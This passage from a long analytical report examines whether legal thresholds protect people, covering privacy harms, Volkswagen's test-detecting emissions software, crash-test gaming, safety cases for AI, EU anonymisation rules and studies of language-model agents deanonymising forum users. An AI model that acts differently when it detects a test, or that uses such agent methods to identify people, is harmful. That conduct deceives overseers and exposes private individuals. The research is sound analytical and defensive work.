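| Relationship | A patient stops confiding in a doctor who revealed a secret |

The stalking case is real, and New Hampshire's supreme court held that the broker had a duty to take reasonable care. The other examples are illustrations.

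Small harms are especially hard to bring to court. If a company sends an unwanted email to 100 million people and each takes three seconds to delete it, the recipients together lose about nine and a half years, but none of them loses enough to justify suing.

Plaintiffs sometimes get around the problem by citing a loss that has little to do with privacy. When iPhone users sued Apple for letting apps collect their data without consent, the court accepted that the transmissions had harmed them by draining their batteries and using up storage. A developer that based its safety target on that ruling could meet it by compressing the data, while still collecting it without consent.

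Even the seven types probably don't cover everything. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) asked people about their own experiences, and they described harms missing from Citron and Solove's list, including a loss of psychological safety. This supports the argument about coverage, but it also makes a list of harms harder to build to, because the list keeps growing. The typology also doesn't rank the harms or specify how likely each one has to be before a developer must act.

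### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to identify privacy violations without first proving an injury. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work, she argues that people share information under norms that depend on the setting, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. A description of a flow specifies the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and the conditions under which it is shared.

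The pilot had told the benefits agency about his HIV so that he could claim disability benefits. When the agency passed his records to the transport department, the information and its subject stayed the same, but the recipient and the conditions under which it was shared changed. An analyst can identify the breach from those two changes, whether or not the pilot suffered any loss.

A breach isn't always wrong, though. The pilot had hidden his condition from the aviation regulator, which checks whether pilots are medically fit to fly, and passengers have an interest in that check. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. This question keeps the theory from protecting bad customs simply because they are established, but answering it requires a moral judgment, and people will disagree about the result.

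Developers can turn parts of the theory of contextual integrity into tests. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) gave language models private information in one setting and checked whether they revealed it in another where people would have kept quiet. GPT-4 revealed it 39 percent of the time and ChatGPT 57 percent. Both models are old, so the scores don't describe current systems, but the test can catch leaks that a search for names and addresses would miss. For example, a model may reveal an employee's pregnancy to her manager without outputting any identifier the manager didn't already have.

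### Volkswagen's emissions software

Economists call the incentive problem Goodhart's law. A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen even to a measure that worked well before, whereas governance misspecification starts with a poor stand-in term.

In the best-known example, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States from the 2009 to 2016 model years with software that detected emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These closely matched the conditions of the federal test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced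 them in normal driving.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three cars on the road. The award was about $69,000, and the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to slides by one of the engineers (Thiruvengadam, 2019). The team drove the cars around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco with portable measuring equipment.

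The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. UBC Wiki's *VW NOx emissions WVU* matches the measurements to the models:

| Car | Multiple of the limit | Grams per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 | 0.65 to 1.5 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 | 0.22 to 0.86 |

The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

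The Volkswagen case is evidence that when a manufacturer knows exactly how a test runs, a pass may reveal almost nothing about what happens outside the test. It doesn't show that obeying the law is insufficient, because Volkswagen's software violated the Clean Air Act.

Cars can also emit much more on the road than in the laboratory without any cheating. West Virginia University measured Fiat Chrysler diesels at 3 to 20 times the emissions limit. Its researcher Daniel Carder later said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a gap of three or four times between road and laboratory wouldn't be surprising. The United States had no on-road standard for such cars at the time.

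ICCT reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before the EU began testing cars on the road in 2017, and found "suspicious" emissions in at least 77 percent of the results, which it took as a sign of illegal software. But Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reported that London's High Court largely rejected such claims against carmakers in July 2026. The trial covered 20 sample cars from five manufacturers, including Mercedes and Ford, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. In October, the court refused the claimants permission to appeal. ICCT and the court examined different sets of cars, but it seems that a car can pollute heavily on the road without a court finding that its maker cheated.

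### A crash test on one side of the car

Crash tests are a cleaner example because nobody broke any rules. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars on tests that go beyond federal requirements. In 2012 it added a small-overlap test, which imitates hitting a tree or pole with the front corner of the car. Only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a "good" rating.

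The institute later took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
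| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

Six of the seven did worse on the passenger's side, but the table makes the problem look slightly worse than it is. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, and it lost marks because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The CR-V's difference was small enough to be normal variation between tests. The other four let the barrier push much further into the cabin on the passenger's side, by 13 inches in the RAV4 and 10 in the Rogue. The RAV4's door also came open, so a real passenger could have fallen out.

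IIHS also put the CR-V and the RAV4 through an older test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits the barrier, and found little difference between the driver's and passenger's sides. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so manufacturers selling worldwide have a reason to strengthen both. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, always on the driver's side. The comparison covers just two cars, but it suggests that the RAV4's weakness came from the design of the small-overlap test rather than a general neglect of passengers.

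The institute had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more cars quickly. That was sensible, since cars often carry only a driver. But a buyer who saw the good rating had no way to know that it applied only to the driver's seat.

The same history supports building to a test, provided the test is good. Drivers of cars with a good small-overlap rating were 12 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor, according to *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that improvements in response to the driver's-side test saved about 3,600 lives by 2024, and that all the institute's crash and roof tests together saved about 48,000. The researchers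 work for IIHS, and their estimates don't adjust for factors such as drivers' ages, though most are close to those of earlier studies that did.

These tests worked partly because the institute kept checking them against deaths on the road. It introduced the small-overlap test after finding that people were still dying in cars that did well on the 40 percent test. It added a passenger's-side test in 2017 and put a dummy in the back seat in 2022 (IIHS, 2025). A developer could use a legal threshold in the same way, by passing it and then checking it against complaints, injuries and losses among the people it is meant to protect.

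### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American employers did something close to rewriting civil rights law by the way they complied with it, which carmakers can't do to a crash test by redesigning a car. As she explained in *Working Law* (2016), the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with anti-discrimination policies, training and internal complaint procedures, which spread between companies until they looked like the normal way to comply.

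Judges then began to treat these procedures as evidence that an employer hadn't discriminated, often without checking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because part of the law's meaning comes from the organizations that are supposed to obey it. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), which she wrote with colleagues, examined about a thousand federal employment decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to employers' procedures more often over time. In 1998 the Supreme Court made such procedures part of a defence to some harassment claims. An employer could avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help it offered.

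Complaint procedures can be effective, but court opinions are a poor guide to how many are, since most complaints never reach a judge. Edelman's evidence is about what judges accept. It means the legal standard a developer faces may partly reflect its own industry's habits. If every vendor publishes the same kind of privacy assessment, a court may come to accept it as adequate, whether or not it protects the people whose data is used.

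The law professor Ari Waldman found signs of this in technology companies. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff about how they designed products. Many engineers thought of privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or keeping data secure, and privacy specialists often had little to do with design. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had earlier interviewed leading chief privacy officers, who described a much broader commitment to earning customers' trust. In Waldman's account, little of that commitment reached the engineers.

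In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman connects these practices with Edelman's theory. Companies hand their legal duties to compliance staff and outside vendors, who tend to see privacy law as a risk to the company. An assessment that should make engineers reconsider a product can then become a form that someone fills in after the product is designed. Interviews can show how this happens and how employees explain it, but not how common it is across the industry. People who agree to discuss their employer's failings may also be unhappier at work than their colleagues.

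### Who decides, and when to stop

A developer that looks beyond the law has to choose which harms to count, which brings back the argument from legitimacy. Using Citron and Solove's list or asking the people affected can make the choice less arbitrary, but those people may disagree. One patient may want a hospital to share no data, while another with a rare disease may want researchers to have all of it. A developer that treats the law as a floor still has to decide which of them to favour.

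Companies also need a way to know when they have done enough. *Providing a Safe Harbor for Those Who Play by the Rules* (Ausness, Barfield and colleagues) describes a fire that killed sixteen people at a Nashville nursing home in September 2003. The building had no sprinklers, but the rules didn't require them for its type, and state inspectors had found it fully compliant only months before. Thirty-two victims sued anyway, and the home settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

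Ausness and colleagues want courts to give much more weight to compliance. They argue that regulators know more about fire safety than jurors do and must decide how to spend limited money. Different juries may also demand different precautions from identical buildings, and fear of ruinous claims may drive useful businesses to close. They add that modern safety rules often reflect the best current practice rather than bare minimums.

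Their point about uncertainty is hard to answer. The nursing home had to guess what a jury would think of its building after a fire, and because the case settled, other homes never learned whether a court would have required sprinklers. Yet a rule that made compliance a complete defence would have left the victims with no claim, even if sprinklers were cheap and everyone in the trade knew they saved lives. A court could take a middle course by using Geistfeld's question and asking whether the drafters of the fire code had considered and rejected sprinklers for this type of building, or had never considered them.

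A duty to prevent harm can be open-ended and still have a limit. Under the negligence formula, a company must keep adding precautions only until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. A duty to prevent every possible harm, by contrast, would be unenforceable, since every company would be in breach of it and regulators could punish whichever ones they liked.

British workplace law is stricter than the negligence formula. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", which courts have interpreted since 1949 to mean that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a machine guard costs £100 and prevents £80 of expected injuries, the negligence formula doesn't require it, but the British rule probably does. Regulators have enforced that duty for decades.

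Both rules require estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers can often estimate these for machines from past accidents, but they have much less evidence when the harm is a patient's loss of trust in a doctor, or when the product is a new AI model.

### Safety cases

Some industries deal with this by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have required one from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

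A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the woman in hiding, the main claim might be that her former partner can't use the chatbot to find her. The developer would then have to support several others:

- The model doesn't reveal her address, even to someone who tries hard to extract it.
- The chatbot doesn't find the address through web search or piece it together from her photographs.
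- If someone does get the address, the company learns of it quickly and can fix the problem.

Extraction tests could support the first claim but not the second. A reviewer can look for missing claims as well as weak evidence, for example by asking whether the partner could get the same information by looking up her sister. The argument applies only to the chatbot as the company has described it, so the company has to make the case again if it later connects the chatbot to a database of property records.

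This gives developers a kind of stopping rule. They can stop when the evidence supports every claim well enough and reviewers have no serious objections left. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, applies the idea to advanced AI and describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

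Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptably safe. If the developer decides, as companies that write their own frontier frameworks largely do, the problem of legitimacy remains. A regulator could instead set the level and leave developers to show how they meet it. That would also be a legal threshold, but one defined in terms of the harm itself.

Safety cases can become symbolic too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's recent safety case should have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, the probable cause of the fire. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they left about 40 percent of the hazards they had listed unresolved. Haddon-Cave recommended that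 the armed forces call these documents "risk cases" and keep them short, so that writers would concentrate on finding what could go wrong.

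## Does making data non-identifiable protect people?

A hospital that publishes anonymous records assumes that nobody can trace a record to a patient, and that patients won't come to harm if nobody can trace them. Either assumption may be false. If attackers can trace the records, the hospital needs better anonymisation, but that won't help people who come to harm without being traced.

European law is a good place to test both assumptions because the EDPB spelled out what it counts as anonymous in draft guidelines it adopted on 7 July 2026.

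### Whose ability to identify people counts

Under the guidelines, data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if it does but nobody relevant can identify that person. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently. An advertising company that recognises people's devices by their browser and screen settings, and picks adverts for each person, has identified those people even if it never learns their names.

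Whether data counts as anonymous can depend on who holds it. EDPS v SRB, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025, concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had asked a failed bank's shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key to the codes. The SRB argued that the comments were anonymous for Deloitte, so it did not have to tell the people who wrote them that Deloitte would receive them. The Court accepted that data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, but ruled against the SRB on the duty to inform, because that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments and could identify everyone who wrote them.

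The EDPB applies the same reasoning to a hospital that sends coded excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. For the institute, the test is whether it could identify the patients. But if a retailer hires an agency to analyse customer records on its behalf, the test for both is whether the retailer could identify the customers. Otherwise companies could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing their work.

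A method of identifying people doesn't count if it is impossible in practice, would take disproportionate time, money or labour, or is illegal. But the EDPB says a legal ban doesn't rule out a method if there is good evidence that people ignore the ban, and that a promise in a contract isn't a legal ban. The board also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify anyone, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. On this point it is stricter than the draft UK guidance.

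### Two approaches and three criteria

A company can test whether its data is anonymous in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it works out what each party who might get the data could do with it. This follows the law closely, but the company may overlook someone's abilities and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. Under the simplified approach, it ignores the differences between parties and assumes that if a method of identifying people exists, somebody can use it. The more likely mistake is then to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB lets companies start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if the data fails the simplified test.

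Both approaches use the same three criteria:

| Criterion | Data passes if | Example of data that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of values belongs to one person | A table with only one woman born in 1931 |
| No linkage | Nobody can match a record with information about the same person elsewhere | A table that shares sex, birth year and postcode with a file of named people |
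| No inference | Nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a person | Phone locations that show where someone sleeps and works |

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails any of them, it needs further analysis, because a unique record or a successful match doesn't always identify a person.

Totals can fail too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the fact that its engineers earn €550,000 a year between them. An internal report shows that it employs six engineers, and that the five in the Product Engineering team cost €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out what the sixth engineer earns:

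€550,000 − €480,000 = €70,000

Neither document has a row about any single engineer. Under the contextual approach, the published total fails to be anonymous only for people who can get the internal report. It could therefore be anonymous for the general public but personal data for the engineer's colleagues, who may be the people she least wants to know her salary.

The no-inference criterion also rules out some tables that satisfy k-anonymity, such as the one of twelve men who all had heart attacks. The EDPB treats a very similar case, a chart of diagnoses by sex, birth year and postcode, as still allowing inferences about individuals.

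The contextual approach can still treat such a table as non-identifiable. The EDPB describes a research institute that keeps one under strong security. The institute accepts that the table might leak through a mistake or a hack, but thinks it extremely unlikely to reach a patient's friends or relatives, the only people who would know that the patient was in it. It therefore concludes that nobody relevant would have that knowledge. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the file or sells it to a stranger, but less so if the thief posts it online, where friends and relatives could see it.

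### With and without one person's record

Almost any data can support an inference about somebody, so the no-inference criterion must distinguish leaks from general findings. Someone who reads that green is a popular colour might guess that a man called Connor likes green. The EDPB doesn't count this as a leak, because the guess comes from information about people in general. An inference breaks the criterion only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and relies on the data in question.

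When a company can't trace how an inference arose, it can use the EDPB's comparison with and without the person's record. The company runs the same anonymisation process on the original dataset and on a copy that leaves out the person's record. If it can infer a fact about the person from the first result but not from the second, the inference relies on that record.

Differential privacy is defined by the same comparison, made for every person and every possible output. A release with a small ε therefore comes close to passing the EDPB's comparison for everyone in the dataset. A company that runs the comparison by hand learns only about the people and inferences it tested. It also has to decide how large a difference matters, because the EDPB refers to a "significantly different" belief without giving a number.

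Both tests can miss what one person's record reveals about another. Suppose a man and a woman who live together both appear in a company's set of phone locations. If the company deletes his record, hers still ends at the same house every night, so someone who knows they live together can still find his address. A company that applied the EDPB's comparison mechanically would conclude that the data reveals nothing about where he lives.

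The 2014 opinion favoured k-anonymity, which fails Cohen and Nissim's test. Some of the data that companies cleared under the opinion and don't have to reassess is therefore likely to be among the most exposed.

### When an AI model counts as anonymous

A trained model usually has no records to isolate or link. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in that data, it is very unlikely that somebody will extract the person's data directly from the model or obtain it by using the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

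Regulators decide case by case whether a model counts as anonymous, and the board expects most models to need a thorough evaluation. Some models can't qualify, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. The evaluation also has to consider people with direct access to the model, because an output filter wouldn't stop them.

A company gains a great deal if its model counts as anonymous. Suppose it trained the model on data it had no right to use, then made sure the model was anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR wouldn't apply to running the model, and that the earlier breach shouldn't make running it unlawful. The GDPR would apply again once the company fed personal data about new people into the model.

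### The proposal to redefine personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information about a person wouldn't count as personal data for one holder merely because another holder could identify that person.

*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) explains that supporters thought the amendment would simply write the Court's approach into the statute. When member states prepared to drop it, Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), representing companies in eleven EU states, told legislators that dropping it was "not a good idea". Regulators wanted the amendment removed. In a joint opinion quoted by IAPP (an association of privacy professionals), the EDPB and the European Data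 Protection Supervisor objected that a definition should state what personal data is "instead of what it is not". They also didn't want the Commission to decide when coded data stops being personal, because that determines where the GDPR applies.

The regulators have mostly won so far. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes that someone can still reverse. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), put these rules in a new Article 29a.

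The European Parliament hadn't agreed on its own position by 22 October. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks there paused because the largest party group was divided. EU leaders had wanted a deal by the end of 2026, but the existing definition applies until there is one.

The Commission's amendment would have moved some datasets outside the GDPR without making any of them harder to trace back to individuals. Its explanatory text, as the Council of the EU set it out in January 2026, gave legal bans as one reason to treat the risk of identification as insignificant. The example was an EU rule that forbids users of shared health data from re-identifying patients. Such a ban probably restrains a university but does much less to stop a criminal who has stolen the university's files.

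### Re-identification with language models

The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI agent could already identify people. The sample was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and web links. An AI agent then tried to identify each person by searching the web.

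The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67 percent. When it named someone, it was right 90 percent of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The agent used clues a skilled investigator would notice, such as someone's employer, city and interests. Until then, the cost of an investigator's time had protected most people.

In a larger test, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models turned each person's posts into a short biography, and software picked the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile. Other models then chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. The researchers kept only matches above a confidence level at which 99 percent were right.

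At that level the method found 45.1 percent of the accounts, or about 445 people, and made four or five mistakes. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent, or one person. Most of the gain came from having models compare the candidates, since the similarity search alone found only 4.4 percent.

Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on interviews in which 125 scientists described how they used AI. The AI company Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some identifying details. The researchers chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers judged 9 of those names to be correct after checking by hand, though they couldn't be certain. Of all their tests, this is the closest to an attack on data that a company has prepared for release, because the interviewees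 hadn't linked themselves to a public profile.

The method does much worse when people reveal little. In a test with film discussions on Reddit, the researchers split each user's posts into two profiles and tried to match them using only opinions about films. When they accepted one wrong match in ten, they matched 3.1 percent of users whose two profiles shared one film, and 48.1 percent of those whose profiles shared at least ten.

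### How far the results carry over

The 226 successes probably overstate the risk to an average forum user. People who link to their LinkedIn profile may write more openly about their jobs than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test profiles are much easier to identify than most. But they argue that the rate of false matches should be similar for typical users, because a careful attacker can decline to guess when there is little evidence.

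Even so, the share of guesses that are right can fall sharply in a real attack. In the 987-profile test, every person had an account to find. An attacker who searches a leaked dataset for a particular employee usually doesn't know whether the employee is in it. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = π · T / (π · T + π · M + (1 − π) · F)

Precision is the share of guesses that are right, and π is the share of targets who are in the data. T is the share of those people whom the attacker matches with the right record, and M is the share whom the attacker matches with the wrong one. F is the share of targets who are not in the data but whom the attacker still matches with a record.

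Suppose an attacker correctly matches 45 percent of the targets who are in the data, wrongly matches 0.5 percent of them, and also wrongly matches 0.5 percent of the targets who are not in the data. If every target is in the data, 99 percent of the attacker's guesses are right. If only one target in a hundred is, the figure drops to 47 percent. An attacker can respond by guessing only when very confident. Based on a test on Reddit users, the researchers estimate that this approach would still find about 9 percent of the people present, with 90 percent of guesses right, even if only one target in 10,000 were in the data.

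A wrong match can hurt someone too. An employer who wrongly connects an applicant with a stranger's posts about drug use may reject the applicant without explaining why. The EDPB's criteria depend on whether an attacker can get accurate results, so they offer little protection against wrong matches that people believe.

Hundreds of forum comments by one person would almost certainly be unique, and so fail the EDPB's first criterion. The experiments therefore show that removing names and other obvious identifiers from free text falls far short of the EU threshold, not that data can meet the threshold and still be traceable. Rules that list the details to remove, such as HIPAA's Safe Harbor, seem most likely to leave people identifiable, because the useful clues were ordinary facts that seldom appear on such lists.

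Lermen and colleagues write that k-anonymity and differential privacy don't account for attacks like theirs. That is a fair criticism of k-anonymity, which requires someone to decide in advance which attributes could identify people. But the guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever method an attacker uses, including a language model. Its practical weakness here is that nobody can publish a person's comments word for word and keep the guarantee.

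The EU threshold accounts for improvements in attackers' methods. Whether a method of identifying people is reasonably likely to be used depends partly on the technology available, so data that was anonymous in 2020 may be personal now. If so, its holder has to follow the GDPR again. This works quite well for data on a hospital's own servers, since the hospital can restrict access or delete the file, but it comes too late if the hospital has published the data, because it can't recall the copies.

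### Harm without identification

In another of the EDPB's examples, a bank has an anonymous dataset of its past loans, which shows that people with a particular combination of attributes often fail to repay. A new applicant, who was never in the dataset, has the same combination, so the bank concludes that she is a high risk. The EDPB considers that the dataset can still meet the no-inference criterion. The bank's conclusion about her is personal data, but it doesn't make the old loan records personal data.

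No amount of anonymisation would help her, as some invented figures show. Suppose 500 past borrowers rented their homes and had changed jobs twice in two years, and 100 of them (20 percent) failed to repay, compared with 5 percent of all borrowers. If the bank deletes any one person's record, the rate stays between 19.8 and 20.1 percent. If it publishes the number of defaults under differential privacy with ε at 0.1, the added noise is typically about ten people, so the rate would be roughly 18 to 22 percent, still far above the 5 percent for all borrowers.

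If the bank refuses everyone with this combination, and new applicants behave like the old ones, four out of five people it refuses would have repaid. The bank may still have a good reason to refuse them. Suppose it earns €8 on a €100 loan that is repaid and loses €50 on one that isn't. If it lends €100 to each of 100 such people, it earns €640 and loses €1,000. Other customers would have to cover the €360 difference, and some of the applicants would end up with debts they couldn't pay.

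Refusing someone a loan because of a group's record is therefore not always wrong. But a person who would have repaid loses the chance to buy a car or start a business because of what strangers did, and keeping those strangers anonymous doesn't protect her. Anonymity may even leave her worse off, because the GDPR doesn't limit how long the bank keeps anonymous data, what it does with them or whom it sells them to.

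As the EDPB noted in its 2024 opinion, developers often train models on some people's data to draw conclusions about others. A test for memorized records can show that such a model doesn't expose the people whose data it was trained on, but it doesn't measure how the model treats the people it is used on.

### Do other laws protect the applicant?

Defenders of the threshold can reply that other rules protect loan applicants, and that anonymisation was never meant to. The bank has to process an applicant's own details to compare her with past borrowers, and the GDPR covers that. She can ask what data the bank holds about her and have mistakes corrected. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Even when such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract, she can ask for human review, give her side and contest the result. Equality law prohibits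 discrimination on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin, and the AI Act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

The reply also avoids treating data as personal whenever someone could use it to draw conclusions about a stranger, which would bring nearly all statistics under the GDPR. It makes more sense to regulate the bank's decision than to restrict everything the bank might learn from.

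But some of these rights are narrower than they look. Article 22 applies only if no human takes a real part in the decision, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee approve the computer's recommendation. The Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But if an employee honestly weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 still doesn't apply, even if the group pattern is the deciding factor.

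The right to correct mistakes doesn't help the applicant if the bank is right that she rents her home and has changed jobs twice. She would want to challenge the use of the 500 old loans to judge her, perhaps because they date from a recession. Her right to see her own data doesn't cover those records, because they aren't about her. Equality law may not help either, because renters aren't a protected group. She would have to show that the rule puts, say, women or an ethnic minority at a particular disadvantage, and a single applicant rarely has the figures to do that.

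Article 22 is under negotiation. The Commission proposed changes to it in the Digital Omnibus, but an early draft of the member states' position dropped them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The European Parliament's draft report of June 2026 also largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

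A loan application is also close to the best case for the reply, because it involves a named applicant, a regulated lender and a decision that someone can contest. But the bank could instead use the same anonymous data to close its branches in districts where many people rent, or to stop advertising cheap loans there. It would need no information about any particular resident. Nobody would receive a refusal, and the residents might never learn what they missed. Data protection law barely covers such a decision, and equality law applies only if the affected residents belong disproportionately to a protected group.

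The reply therefore works where a specific law covers the decision and people can use that law in practice. A developer who relies on this reply should be able to name the law, not just show that the training data was anonymous.

### What would settle the question

We still lack a fair test of whether people can be identified from data that has passed the EU criteria. Companies and hospitals could give such datasets to independent teams equipped with current AI models, under secure conditions. The data holder would keep the patients' names and score the guesses, so the researchers wouldn't judge their own matches. Lermen and colleagues had to judge their own when they tried to identify the scientists. The 2010 test of US hospital records used this kind of check, but its researchers matched on only three attributes.

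The list of targets should include many people who aren't in the data, since they are the source of false matches. The holders should also report results separately for people with unusual records, because an average risk of one in 10,000 could hide a group of patients with rare diseases whom anyone can find. If skilled teams found almost nobody, even when they repeated the test with newer models, that would be good grounds to trust the threshold to protect against identification. If they kept finding people in data that had passed, the criteria, or the way companies apply them, would have to change.

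To check its group inferences, a bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and see how many repay. This would measure how many reliable people the model turns away, and whether its mistakes fall more on some groups. The bank would lose some money on these loans, which is one reason a regulator might have to ask for this test.

Regulators would also need to know how often people use their rights. They could follow everyone a bank refuses and count how many learn why, how many ask for a human review, and how many get a different answer. Suppose 400 of 500 refused applicants would have repaid. If only 20 of those 400 ask for a review and 10 succeed, the right to a review helps 10 of them. Decisions such as closing a branch would need a different study, such as one that compares how easily people can borrow in districts that lost a branch and in similar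 districts that kept theirs.

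## Does preventing verbatim copying protect authors?

A language model can harm a novelist without reproducing a page of her book, just as anonymous loan records can harm an applicant who was never in them. The model might give readers a summary they read instead of the book, or help other people write in her style. How much authors benefit from developers' measures against word-for-word copying depends partly on whether the measures work, and partly on how much of authors' losses involve copied text.

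### How developers prevent copying

Models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so developers remove repeated passages before training, a step called deduplication. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used dataset. Models they trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often. Famous novels are harder to deduplicate because reviews, fan sites and study guides quote different passages, and deleting extra copies of the book leaves those quotations in place.

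Developers can also change how a model is trained. A language model normally learns by predicting every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In 2024 Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed the "goldfish loss", which doesn't train the model to predict some of the tokens, always the same ones in a given passage. The model has to guess those tokens when it generates the passage, so its output tends to diverge from the original. In one test, the researchers trained a model on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeating each one 100 times. The model could reproduce 84 of the articles verbatim after normal training and none after training with the goldfish loss.

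After training, developers can teach a chatbot to refuse requests for protected text. They can also add an output filter, a separate program that compares each answer with an index of existing works and blocks any with a long enough match. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that checks about 150 characters of code at a time against public code.

An output filter runs on the company's own servers, so if the company releases the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can use the model without the filter.

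### The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice

The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models mostly concerns how developers collect data. Developers who sign the code agree to adopt a copyright policy and name a contact for complaints. Their web crawlers must not bypass paywalls, must avoid sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers, and must respect machine-readable opt-outs, such as a file on a website with instructions for crawlers to stay away.

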